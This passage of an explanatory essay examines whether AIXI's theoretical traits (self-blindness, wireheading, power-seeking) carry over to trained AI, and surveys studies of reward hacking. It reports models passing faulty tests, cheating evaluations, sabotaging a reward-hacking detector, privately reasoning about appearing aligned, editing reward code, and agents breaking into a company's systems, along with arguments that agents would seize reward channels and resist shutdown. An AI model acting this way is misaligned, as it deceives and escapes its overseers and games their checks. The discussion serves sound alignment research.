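A model can behave like a Bayesian without working like one inside, so the researchers also tried to read the models' beliefs about the user from their internal activity. This worked for both trained models, but more accurately for the one trained on the Bayesian's recommendations. That model also used its beliefs about as well as Bayes' rule would. The other model's beliefs contained information that it didn't use in its recommendations. Copying the first model's beliefs into the second made the second's recommendations more Bayesian, but still less so than the first's.

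## Blindness to one's own body

An approximation might inherit an ideal's weaknesses as well as its strengths. AIXI, for example, can't represent the fact that its thinking happens in a machine inside the world. If engineers could put AIXI into a robot, it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. Writers on AI alignment call this the anvil problem, and they disagree about whether a machine modelled on AIXI would have it.

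### Why AIXI leaves itself out

AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, but no program can compute AIXI. So none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

The definition of AIXI also separates the agent from its environment. Hutter models them as two machines that exchange actions and observations, and gives each a work tape that the other can't reach, so nothing in the environment can interfere with the agent's calculations. When AIXI evaluates an action, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step.

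Suppose a robot expects to earn a point for each of its next 100 moves, and would earn 5 extra points by dropping an anvil on the metal box that contains its computer. If none of the robot's models connects the box with its ability to act, it expects 105 points from dropping the anvil and 100 from leaving the box alone. In fact, dropping the anvil would destroy the computer, so the robot would earn only the 5 extra points.

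*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that this weakness comes from AIXI's structure, so more data or computing power would not fix it. If this is right, computable versions of AIXI will have the same weakness.

### AIXItl

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, chooses among programs of at most l bits. It first searches through proofs and admits only programs that provably never overestimate their future reward, so no program can be chosen because of an inflated estimate. In each cycle, it runs every admitted program for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates the total reward it will collect from then on, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

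Hutter shows that AIXItl is, in this sense, at least as good as any other agent that has the same limits on length and time and whose performance can be proved. Each cycle takes about t · 2^l steps. With l = 100 bits and t = one million steps per program, that is about 1.3 × 10^36 steps. A machine performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action.

AIXItl can't represent itself either. It runs up to 2^l programs for t steps each, which takes far more than t steps, so it exceeds the time limit it places on those programs. It also keeps the separation between agent and environment, because it compares estimates of reward under AIXI's prior, and no environment in that prior can affect the agent's calculations.

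### MC-AIXI and its games

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presents MC-AIXI, a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. MC-AIXI replaces AIXI's programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from the few bits before it. For example, a small tree might use only the last bit, while a larger one might also use the bit before it when the last bit was a 1. MC-AIXI averages the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth and gives smaller trees more weight, as AIXI does with shorter programs. An efficient algorithm calculates this average exactly.

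To choose an action, MC-AIXI samples possible futures from these predictions and spends more samples on actions that have done well so far. In training it sampled 500 futures per move and looked 2 to 12 moves ahead. AIXI explores whenever the information is worth the reward it gives up, but judging this requires looking many moves ahead. Veness and colleagues therefore made MC-AIXI take some random actions while it learned.

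The table shows results for eight small games, with enough training and search for near-optimal play.

| Game | Moves of training | Seconds of search per move | Average reward per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
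| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, the agent gains 10 points for opening the door that hides a pot of gold and loses 100 for opening the one that hides a tiger. It loses a point each time it listens, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent can listen only while sitting and must stand up before it can open a door. When Veness and colleagues replaced MC-AIXI's search with one that plans only the next action, its score in this game fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average score against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056.

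MC-AIXI also played a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

Running away from ghosts is a much easier lesson than the one about the anvil, even though it looks like self-preservation. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the agent loses 50 points and a new game starts. The agent can therefore learn from losing many lives, while its computer is never in danger. The theoretical support for MC-AIXI has the same limitation. Veness and colleagues argue, not quite rigorously, that its average reward approaches the best possible in a class of environments where the agent can always get back to any earlier situation, which it cannot do once its computer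 is crushed.

MC-AIXI is also blind to its computer simply because it can model very little. In Pac-Man, its predictions depend on at most the last 96 bits, or fewer than four moves. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound, so it couldn't recognise an anvil. Its scores therefore aren't evidence about whether a more capable approximation would have the anvil problem.

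### Whether AIXI could learn to fear the anvil

Bensinger imagines a defender of AIXI who proposes training it with rewards. A supervisor would lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it started to lift the anvil, so it would learn to leave anvils alone without having to understand death. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to avoid only what its supervisor notices, which may not include every danger. It might also work out that punishments come from someone pressing a button, and pick up the anvil when nobody is there to press it.

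A commenter on the essay points out that pain trains people in much the same way, imperfectly but well enough. Another, a parent, adds that young children survive only because adults watch them. So an agent can survive without a concept of death if someone who has the concept protects it. But this protection fails against dangers the protector doesn't foresee, and an agent much more capable than its protector might meet many of those.

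AIXI would be safer if it could learn about death itself. Bensinger thinks this unlikely, because a program that prints everything AIXI has seen and then stops is longer than a similar program that carries on. Wyeth replies in a comment that AIXI does consider programs that fall into an endless loop and never print anything again, and that such a program can sometimes be the most plausible explanation of the data. One of the AIXI specialists who responded to Bensinger's argument adds that an end to all observations hardly differs from an endless black screen with the lowest possible reward, which AIXI certainly considers. So AIXI has hypotheses that resemble death, but it is unclear whether it would give them enough weight before the anvil falls.

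People learn that they can die from the deaths of others, because they recognise that those others are the same kind of thing as themselves. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't draw this inference, even from the destruction of an identical machine, because it doesn't regard itself as that kind of machine. A commenter suggests putting several AIXItls in a room with mirrors and letting each read the others' observations. If an anvil crushed one of them and its signal turned to garbage, the rest might conclude that anvils would do the same to them. Another commenter objects that the survivors' own observations would continue, so the crash would only be another observation to them.

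The preference for short programs may favour the suggestion, because a program that treats all the machines alike is simpler than one that makes an exception for the machine whose observations it has to predict. But every program AIXI considers must single that machine out anyway, since it takes the machine's actions as input and prints the machine's observations. Whether the exception makes the program longer therefore depends on details that neither side has worked out. Bensinger accepts that his criticism would be badly wrong if AIXI eventually formed a concept of death.

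### A trade that requires a change of program

An agent might protect its computer perfectly and still miss a reward because it doesn't treat its own program as part of the world. In a hypothetical trading game, a robot has cargo worth $1 and a trader has cargo worth $100. The trader will swap only after reading part of the robot's memory and finding a short program there that is certain to hand over the $1 cargo. A few lines of hand-written code can win the $100 cargo. AIXItl never wins it, however often it plays, because it can change only the part of the memory that holds its next action, and the rest contains AIXItl itself.

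Few real traders read their partners' memory, but a computer's heat can reveal something about its calculations. Suppose the robot can either cooperate or perform a long calculation that shows it how to cheat. Each side gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if the trader refuses. A trader who refuses whenever the robot's computer warms up will always refuse AIXItl, because AIXItl runs its whole collection of programs in every cycle and can't choose to compute less.

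A person under a brain scanner would also struggle to produce whatever pattern of activity a trader demanded, so this standard may be too high. The failure also depends on how engineers connect AIXItl to its machine. They could treat each of its outputs as a complete program, let the robot run that program for a while, and then restore AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl could then put the trader's short program into memory without changing its own mathematics, though it still wouldn't represent its dependence on the backup.

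### An agent that thinks its choices have no effect

Paul Christiano describes nearly the opposite failure in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. His agent discovers that physics governs its computer, concludes that its choices have no effect, and starts to behave erratically.

He imagines a computer in an indestructible box with one wire for input and one for output. To keep things simple, he assumes that a short program describes the whole universe, and that about 10,000 more bits are enough to specify what travels along the wires. Like AIXI, the agent looks for short programs that take its actions as input and print its observations. Christiano compares two of them:

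- Model 1 puts the agent's chosen actions on the output wire and lets everything else follow the laws of physics.
- Model 2 ignores the agent's chosen actions and lets everything follow the laws of physics, including the computer in the box.

Both models predict the observations perfectly, because the laws of physics make the computer send the same actions down the output wire. But Model 1 needs extra code to override physics at that wire. Christiano estimates that this code takes about 10,000 bits, so Model 2 gets about 2^10,000 times as much weight.

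If Model 2 is true, every choice leads to the same future. The model therefore adds the same amount to the value of each action and doesn't affect the decision. The agent still wouldn't act as if Model 1 were true, because many absurd models are also shorter than Model 1. For example, one agrees with Model 2 except that a particular string of 19 bits earns a large reward. If that exception took 100 bits to write, the model would have 2^9,900 times the weight of Model 1. The agent would try the string, receive nothing, and move on to another string.

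A commenter replies that the absurd models should cancel out, since every model that rewards a string has an equally simple counterpart that punishes it. Christiano considers this possible but extremely unlikely, because the cancellation would have to be almost perfect. If the rewarding model were one bit shorter than the punishing one, the difference between their weights would still be about 2^9,900 times the weight of Model 1.

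An approximation might escape this problem because its computer can't simulate a universe that contains itself, and so can check only a few of Model 2's predictions about the output wire. Model 1's predictions are easy to check because they are copies of the agent's choices. Suppose the agent gives Model 2 an even chance of being wrong about each bit the agent can't check. Each of these bits then halves the probability that Model 2 has been right throughout, and after 10,000 of them its advantage has disappeared.

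Christiano doubts that this would save the agent, and he thinks that relying on an AI not to realise something is fragile in general. A sensible reasoner would assign some fixed probability to Model 2 being exactly right. If that probability were one in a million, Model 2 would lose about 20 bits of its advantage once, and would stay about 9,980 bits ahead no matter how many predictions went unchecked. People reason this way when they accept that physics governs their brains, even though nobody can simulate their own brain.

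The agent might also be able to see the signals inside its own computer that cause its output. Model 1 would then have to rely on physics to predict those signals, and would gain little by overriding physics one step later. Or the agent's inference software might already use the fact that an algorithm produces the agent's outputs.

True AIXI could not form this belief in the same way, because no program that simulates physics could produce AIXI's choices. Christiano has to pretend that a physical computer can perform perfect Solomonoff induction before he turns to approximations. An approximation's choices come from a program, so Model 2 can be literally true of it, and the approximation could therefore acquire a flaw that the ideal doesn't have.

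In a comment on Christiano's essay, Wyeth replies that AIXI's models receive its actions as free inputs, so they don't have to explain where the actions come from. He thinks Christiano's argument applies mainly if something can corrupt the agent's actions, or if the agent is a different kind of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. He also expects that models in which the actions have no effect will cancel out of the decision.

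In a realistic case, predicting a computer's choices from physics requires a long description of the computer. A model that receives the choices as input can leave that description out. This helps less in Christiano's simplified universe, where the short description of the universe already covers the computer. The 10,000 bits there specify where the actions enter the world, and Model 1 needs those bits even if the actions themselves require none. Wyeth's point about cancelling is right for Model 2, but in the absurd models the actions do have an effect.

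### Learning from harmless damage

Wyeth reports in a comment on Bensinger's essay that Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. A robot with a camera can watch its own hand as it writes, so it will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces its actions. That exception matters because the anvil problem is about the robot destroying that part.

Wyeth has proposed a way for AIXI to learn about that part too. Suppose engineers hold a magnet near the robot's computer, and the robot raises its right arm when AIXI would have chosen the left. The natural way to extend AIXI to such cases is to have it treat the recorded action, "right", as its own choice. AIXI then has nothing to explain, because the recorded choice matches the arm it saw go up.

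Wyeth's "off-policy" version ignores the recorded actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step. It concludes that it chose "left" but saw the right arm go up. A simple explanation is that magnets near that box interfere with its choices. After enough harmless experiments, it could infer that an anvil would interfere with its choices permanently.

The proven part is that if a computable process corrupts the agent's actions, the off-policy version earns the same expected reward as AIXI would in a world that altered the effects of its actions in the same way. AIXI already considers such worlds, so it can learn about corruption as it learns about anything else.

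However, the inference from magnets to anvils is informal, and it requires engineers to run the right experiments before they give the robot an anvil. The theorem also assumes that the agent can recalculate its past choices exactly. An approximation that is given a faster computer might find better choices than the ones it made before and mistake its old errors for interference.

### Ideals that include themselves

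Another approach is to define a new ideal reasoner that does consider worlds containing itself. But self-prediction can lead to contradiction. If a program queries a perfect predictor about whether the program will output 1, then does the opposite of what was predicted, neither "yes" nor "no" can be the right answer.

A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It answers "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below, and may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

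The contrary program can now query the oracle about whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may answer randomly in this borderline case, so the contradiction disappears.

Theorists have used such oracles to define a version of AIXI that considers every program with access to the oracle. The agent is such a program, because it can use the oracle to choose its actions. The worlds it considers can therefore include other agents like it. But many reflective oracles are possible, and nobody has found a reason to prefer one of them. The agent also still treats its actions as inputs from outside the world.

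*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also removes this separation. Its agents consider "universes", each of which describes the agent, how it learns, and everything around it. The agents therefore predict their own actions as well as their observations. In the earlier example, such an agent could consider a universe in which crushing the metal box ends its useful actions. If it used that prediction to value its choices, it would expect 5 points from dropping the anvil instead of 105. It would still need evidence that it lived in such a universe.

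These agents choose the action they would be most pleased to learn they had taken. This helps with Christiano's problem. An agent that accepts Model 2 can't override physics, but it can consider what else would be true if physics made it choose a certain action. That action would also travel down the output wire, so the choice matters again. The method works less well for an action the agent is almost certain it won't take, because its estimate of what would follow then depends on improbable models, as it did before.

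Some of these results apply to computable agents. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent's predictions converge on the truth if the universes it considers include the true one, with the agent in it. The result doesn't require unlimited computing power, so it covers any computable agent that meets this condition, which they call a "grain of truth". The condition is hard to meet with a rich set of universes. Considering more universes makes the agent more complex, and it can easily become too complex to appear in any of them, as AIXItl does.

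Meulemans and colleagues' universal agent meets the condition while considering every computable universe, but it needs a reflective oracle. No computable agent could do the same, because it would have to be a computable predictor that learns every computable source, which Putnam's argument rules out. A program can approximate a reflective oracle with answers that eventually settle, but it can't always determine when they have settled.

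Practical agents may avoid the separation in a simpler way. Meulemans and colleagues note that current AI agents based on foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) also predict actions and observations together. Such an agent can represent the possibility that damage to a computer would change what the agent does next. Its training data probably also contain plenty of evidence that heavy objects can damage computers, though it would still have to apply that evidence to the computer it runs on.

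## Taking control of the reward signal

An agent that can represent its own computer as part of the world can also represent the source of its reward. The reward might be a number sent over a wire when a supervisor presses a button or a program marks the agent's work. If the agent's only purpose is to receive high numbers, it would do best to take over the wire and send itself the highest number, which researchers call wireheading. Wireheading is the main example of a purpose-level property because it seems to follow from seeking reward.

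The argument is strong for ideal reward maximisers, which seek reward by definition. It is less certain for trained systems, because a system shaped by rewards may end up seeking something other than reward.

### The delusion box

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau (2011) formalised a similar argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The box runs the program on the observation that follows the action, and the agent receives the result. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged.

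One of their agents is a version of AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1. Its reward arrives as part of its observation, so it can program the box to deliver 1 at every step. Suppose it isn't sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it would earn in a world with a box if it left the box alone. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most

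P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

because the agent can't do better than full reward even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 per step by honest work will switch to the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, a warning Bill Hibbard repeats in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). One gap is that the arguments assume the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as necessary, but P stays at zero for a small agent with no hypothesis that includes the box.

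The agent's purpose matters too. Ring and Orseau compare the reward seeker with three other agents:

- A goal seeker wants to see a particular sequence of observations as soon as possible. Suppose the sequence is 3 observations long, but producing it honestly takes 10 steps. The value of success halves with each step of delay, so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128.
- A prediction seeker wants to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show it something easy to predict.
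- A knowledge seeker wants observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, because observations that it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world behind the box.

They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only possible programs are the original agent, which always sets the box to deliver a reward of 1, and a "simpleton", which always sets it to deliver 0. The reward is 1 exactly when the original program is intact, so the agent maximises reward by surviving. It replaces only the reward and still sees the rest of the world, so it can watch for threats. Unlike AIXI, it would have a reason to stop an anvil from destroying its computer.

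Daniel Dewey concluded in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning, which trains or guides an agent with rewards, can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this isn't a human goal. He proposed agents that are uncertain which goal is right and treat their observations as evidence about it. Hibbard's alternative is an agent that first infers a model of the world and then values what the model contains. If such an agent wants a tidy room, it places no value on a camera picture that it knows is fake.

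### An ambiguity that rewards cannot remove

Most real agents don't have a box ready to use. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would look for an equivalent, because it can't work out from its rewards what they are supposed to represent.

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn what determines its reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

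- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number that the camera sees.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, the second hypothesis, that reward depends on what the camera records, is right, and the agent can then get full reward forever without improving the world. Rewarding it for better behaviour doesn't prevent this, since every such reward also fits the second hypothesis.

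The full argument in the paper needs six assumptions:

1. The agent can think of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what it could gain by learning more.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. A test that separates the hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true.
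5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to the conclusion that the agent will experiment and then intervene. The third requires less than it seems to. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of one in 1,000, the test uses up 1 point of reward, and control of the camera would bring a million extra points. The expected gain from the test is about 1,000 points, so the agent will run it. A bias would have to push the probability below one in a million to prevent the test.

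The last two assumptions concern whether people could stop the agent. Cohen and colleagues use them to conclude that it would outcompete people for resources such as energy, according to the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. In an article for The Decoder, they write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

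AIXI meets the first two assumptions by construction. Whether it meets the third depends on the universal computer that defines its prior, since a strange enough choice of computer could build in almost any bias. A practical agent might also fail the first two, but those depend on capability, which engineers are trying to increase. The more serious doubt is whether practical agents choose their actions by predicting reward at all.

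### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of trained networks. His argument is easiest to see in a simple training rule, the policy gradient. A network with weights θ takes an action a in a situation s, the engineers' program computes a reward R, and the rule changes the weights by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

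Here α is a small step size and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so a high reward raises the chance that the network repeats it.

AIXI's definition uses reward in the formula that chooses each action, whereas here reward appears only in the formula that changes the network. The network therefore need not receive R as an input or predict it. The update strengthens whatever calculations led to the rewarded action, and these may have nothing to do with reward.

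In Turner's example, people press a reward button to train a robot to put rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those calculations. Later the robot learns that the button exists and what it does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. A robot that cares about tidiness might even avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would lead it to tidy less.

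Theorists have proved that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the learner to try everything. Suppose pressing the button gives 100 times as much reward as tidying, but the network presses it only once in a billion moves. In a million moves of training, the chance that it ever presses the button is about one in 1,000. If it never does, the large reward never affects the network's training.

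Another common argument is that training selects for networks that get high reward, and so for networks that want it. Turner thinks the same reasoning would wrongly imply that most people mainly aim to pass on their genes, because evolution selected for that. Selection for reward also favours pursuing anything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, training favours reaching red things as much as reaching the goal or getting reward.

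Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward signal, but he denies that real trained systems approach AIXI as they improve. If he is right, reward-seeking does not carry over, because it comes from AIXI's purpose and the systems supposed to approximate AIXI have a different one.

### When a learner can come to seek reward

Paul Christiano replied that a network that understands its situation well would score higher by choosing actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. Training would therefore tend to favour choosing actions for their expected reward. For example, if a scorer wrongly fails 1 correct solution in 50, a network that aims for correct solutions will score at most 98%, while one that works out what the scorer accepts could score 100%.

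This reply also weakens Turner's point about exploration. A robot may never touch a reward button during training, but a network that attempts thousands of tasks will keep running into mistakes in the scoring. It would learn purely to complete tasks only if the rewards matched task completion almost perfectly, which is hard to arrange. But the network could learn a separate trick for each kind of mistake rather than a general desire for reward.

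Whether a system seeks reward also depends on its algorithm. Some programs, such as MC-AIXI, calculate before each move which plan will bring the most reward. MC-AIXI's designers kept this step when they simplified AIXI, so it seeks reward by construction and would take over its reward channel if its small model could represent doing so. Turner's objection applies best to networks with no explicit planner, and he suggests that the important factor is how much of a system's computation consists of searching through plans as it runs. The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees about how far the objection extends and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports this view and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

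Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that a network would form its main goals before it had any concept of reward, as children come to love their friends before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards and reward-seeking machines before it is trained with rewards. Training with rewards can then strengthen thoughts about reward. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner says he now considers reward-seeking systems more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that a model might learn from this text that clever AIs always pursue reward, conclude that it is a clever AI, and behave accordingly. He still predicts that training with rewards will not turn a system into a reward seeker "spontaneously".

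### How often models exploit their graders

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score in a way that a system's designers didn't intend. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured this by giving models programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written instructions. No honest solution could pass, so every pass showed that the model had followed the tests instead of the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set. On another set, its pass rate fell from over 80% to about 1% when stricter wording told it to stop and report any faulty test. A model that valued passing above everything else should not have stopped so easily, though it might have taken the new wording as a sign of what would now count as success.

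When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the model cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of runs on a larger set of software tasks. METR thinks the rates probably differed because the research tasks let the model read the whole scoring program. The cheating did not come from misunderstanding the request, because when METR described this kind of cheating to o3 and asked whether it was what the user would want, the model answered no ten times out of ten.

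In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Given Christiano's reply, we would expect this behaviour from capable systems that have learned that scores matter. An agent that only wanted to know what the task required might also behave this way.

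Not every model behaves like this. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which two agents share a computer cluster. The researchers deliberately left the rules loose and ran each model 100 times in each of two roles. They counted reward hacking attempts from the agents' recorded commands, jobs and messages, without relying on another model's judgement. These attempts included altering the other agent's jobs and sending it fake system messages. Among 1,000 agents, most of the reward hacking came from a single model. If reward hacking followed simply from training with rewards, it should have been spread more evenly across the models.

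### What learning to cheat does to a model

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid examined what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were exploitable.

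The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned privately in half of its answers about how to appear better behaved than it was. Ordinary safety training then improved its behaviour in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

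In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The two models collected similar rewards for similar tricks but developed different characters, which is hard to explain if rewards simply instil a desire for reward. Turner's account fits the result better. He holds that the effect of a reward depends on the thoughts that led to the rewarded action, and those thoughts would differ between a model that has permission to cheat and one that cheats despite knowing that it shouldn't.

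The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose the exploitable tasks and supplied the documents. But the sabotage complicates the division between purpose and brute force, because it doesn't require a huge search and the theory of AIXI gives no reason to expect it from an agent that seeks reward.

### Wanting a good score and wanting reward

A student who wants a high grade could learn the subject, find out which answers the examiner marks as correct, or break into the school's records and change the grade. Turner argues that nearly all reward hacking seen so far resembles the second option. Models find unintended ways to pass tests, but they rarely try to change the number that the training process records.

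His main evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Anthropic. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly sophisticated ways, beginning with flattery. They then tested it on a task outside that series, where it could edit the program that calculated its reward. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that training on the earlier tasks didn't make that model a consistent reward seeker. The result may not hold for the far more capable models of 2026.

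Turner also proposes a test in which a system chooses between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward. A reward seeker should reliably choose the reward. His prediction fails if someone publishes a system that does so more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tries to influence the reward signal. The behaviour has to come from ordinary training, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so.

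Such a test is necessary because a model's explanations of its behaviour don't settle the question. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be pursuing reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase from its training data.

Models can also cheat without having been trained on faulty rewards. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from gaming a task afterwards. Identifying the first requires comparing the model's behaviour with the reward that trained it, so a study that finds models cheating at chess but never examines their training doesn't show that they learned to cheat from faulty rewards. The essay suggests that training a model to be eager to satisfy users could make it game tasks more often, even if none of its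 training tasks could be gamed.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has changed its reward or found an unintended way to do the task. A participant in the discussion of Turner's later essay mentions a model that had to make a program run faster and altered the timer instead. Another participant replies that the timer is an input to the reward calculation, like a camera, so the model left the calculation alone. But Cohen and colleagues' agent also leaves the calculation alone when it puts a sheet of paper in front of the camera. By their standard, altering the timer is intervening in the provision of reward, even if by Turner's it is only gaming the task.

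The behaviour that theorists derived for the ideal reasoner has therefore partly carried over, but the reason for it may not have. One participant doubts that the reason matters in practice, since a model in use usually has no reward signal to overwrite. Others reply that a true reward seeker would call for different precautions, with developers worrying less about whether it had learned the wrong goal and more about securing the machinery that delivers the reward. It might also behave unpredictably once that machinery was gone, whereas a model that aims to satisfy scorers could keep doing so in any job where someone checks its work.

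### Whether trained systems have a stable purpose

A purpose-level property can carry over only to a system that has a purpose. Two studies seem to disagree about whether language models have one.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how consistent models' preferences are. They asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, repeating questions and changing the order of the options. They then tried to explain all the choices by giving each event a mean value μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers A to B should be

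Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If three events have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, the model should prefer the first to the second 84% of the time, the second to the third 84% of the time, and the first to the third 98% of the time. If it mostly prefers the third to the first, no set of values will fit.

The fit improved as models became more capable. The probability of circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also more often picked whatever their earlier choices ranked highest when the researchers asked open questions instead of offering pairs of options, so the rankings have some influence beyond the original questions. But these are answers to short questions about imaginary events, and a model could answer consistently without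 pursuing any of those events when it acts.

Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how models fail. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one another. They define incoherence as

variance / (bias² + variance)

If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 13, its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. If it outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average is right and its incoherence is 1. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal should have low incoherence, because its errors would consistently be in the same direction.

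The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on the hardest tasks they were no more coherent, and sometimes less. Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

These findings are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers to find a ranking, and put the variation into σ². Hägele and colleagues study such variation directly, on tasks where mistakes can accumulate over many steps. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still be unreliable at bringing about the ones it ranks highest. Incoherence is also the proportion of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, total error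 falls from 18 to 5, but incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

The same calculation applies to reward hacking. If a run scores 1 when the model does the task honestly and 0 when it cheats, and the model cheats with probability p, then the bias is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is 1 − p. In METR's figures, o3 cheated in 30% of runs overall, which gives an incoherence of 0.7 and makes the cheating look erratic. On one of the research tasks, however, it cheated in all 21 runs, so its incoherence there was 0. An observer could have predicted its behaviour on that task by assuming that it wanted a high score, whatever was happening inside the network.

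## The tendency to seek power

An agent that wants to protect its reward signal has a reason to stop people from switching the agent off. So does an agent that wants to cure a disease, because it can't work on a cure once it is off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few means, such as survival and resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If the thesis is right, seeking power is a purpose-level property that follows from almost any purpose, and we could predict it without knowing what an agent wants.

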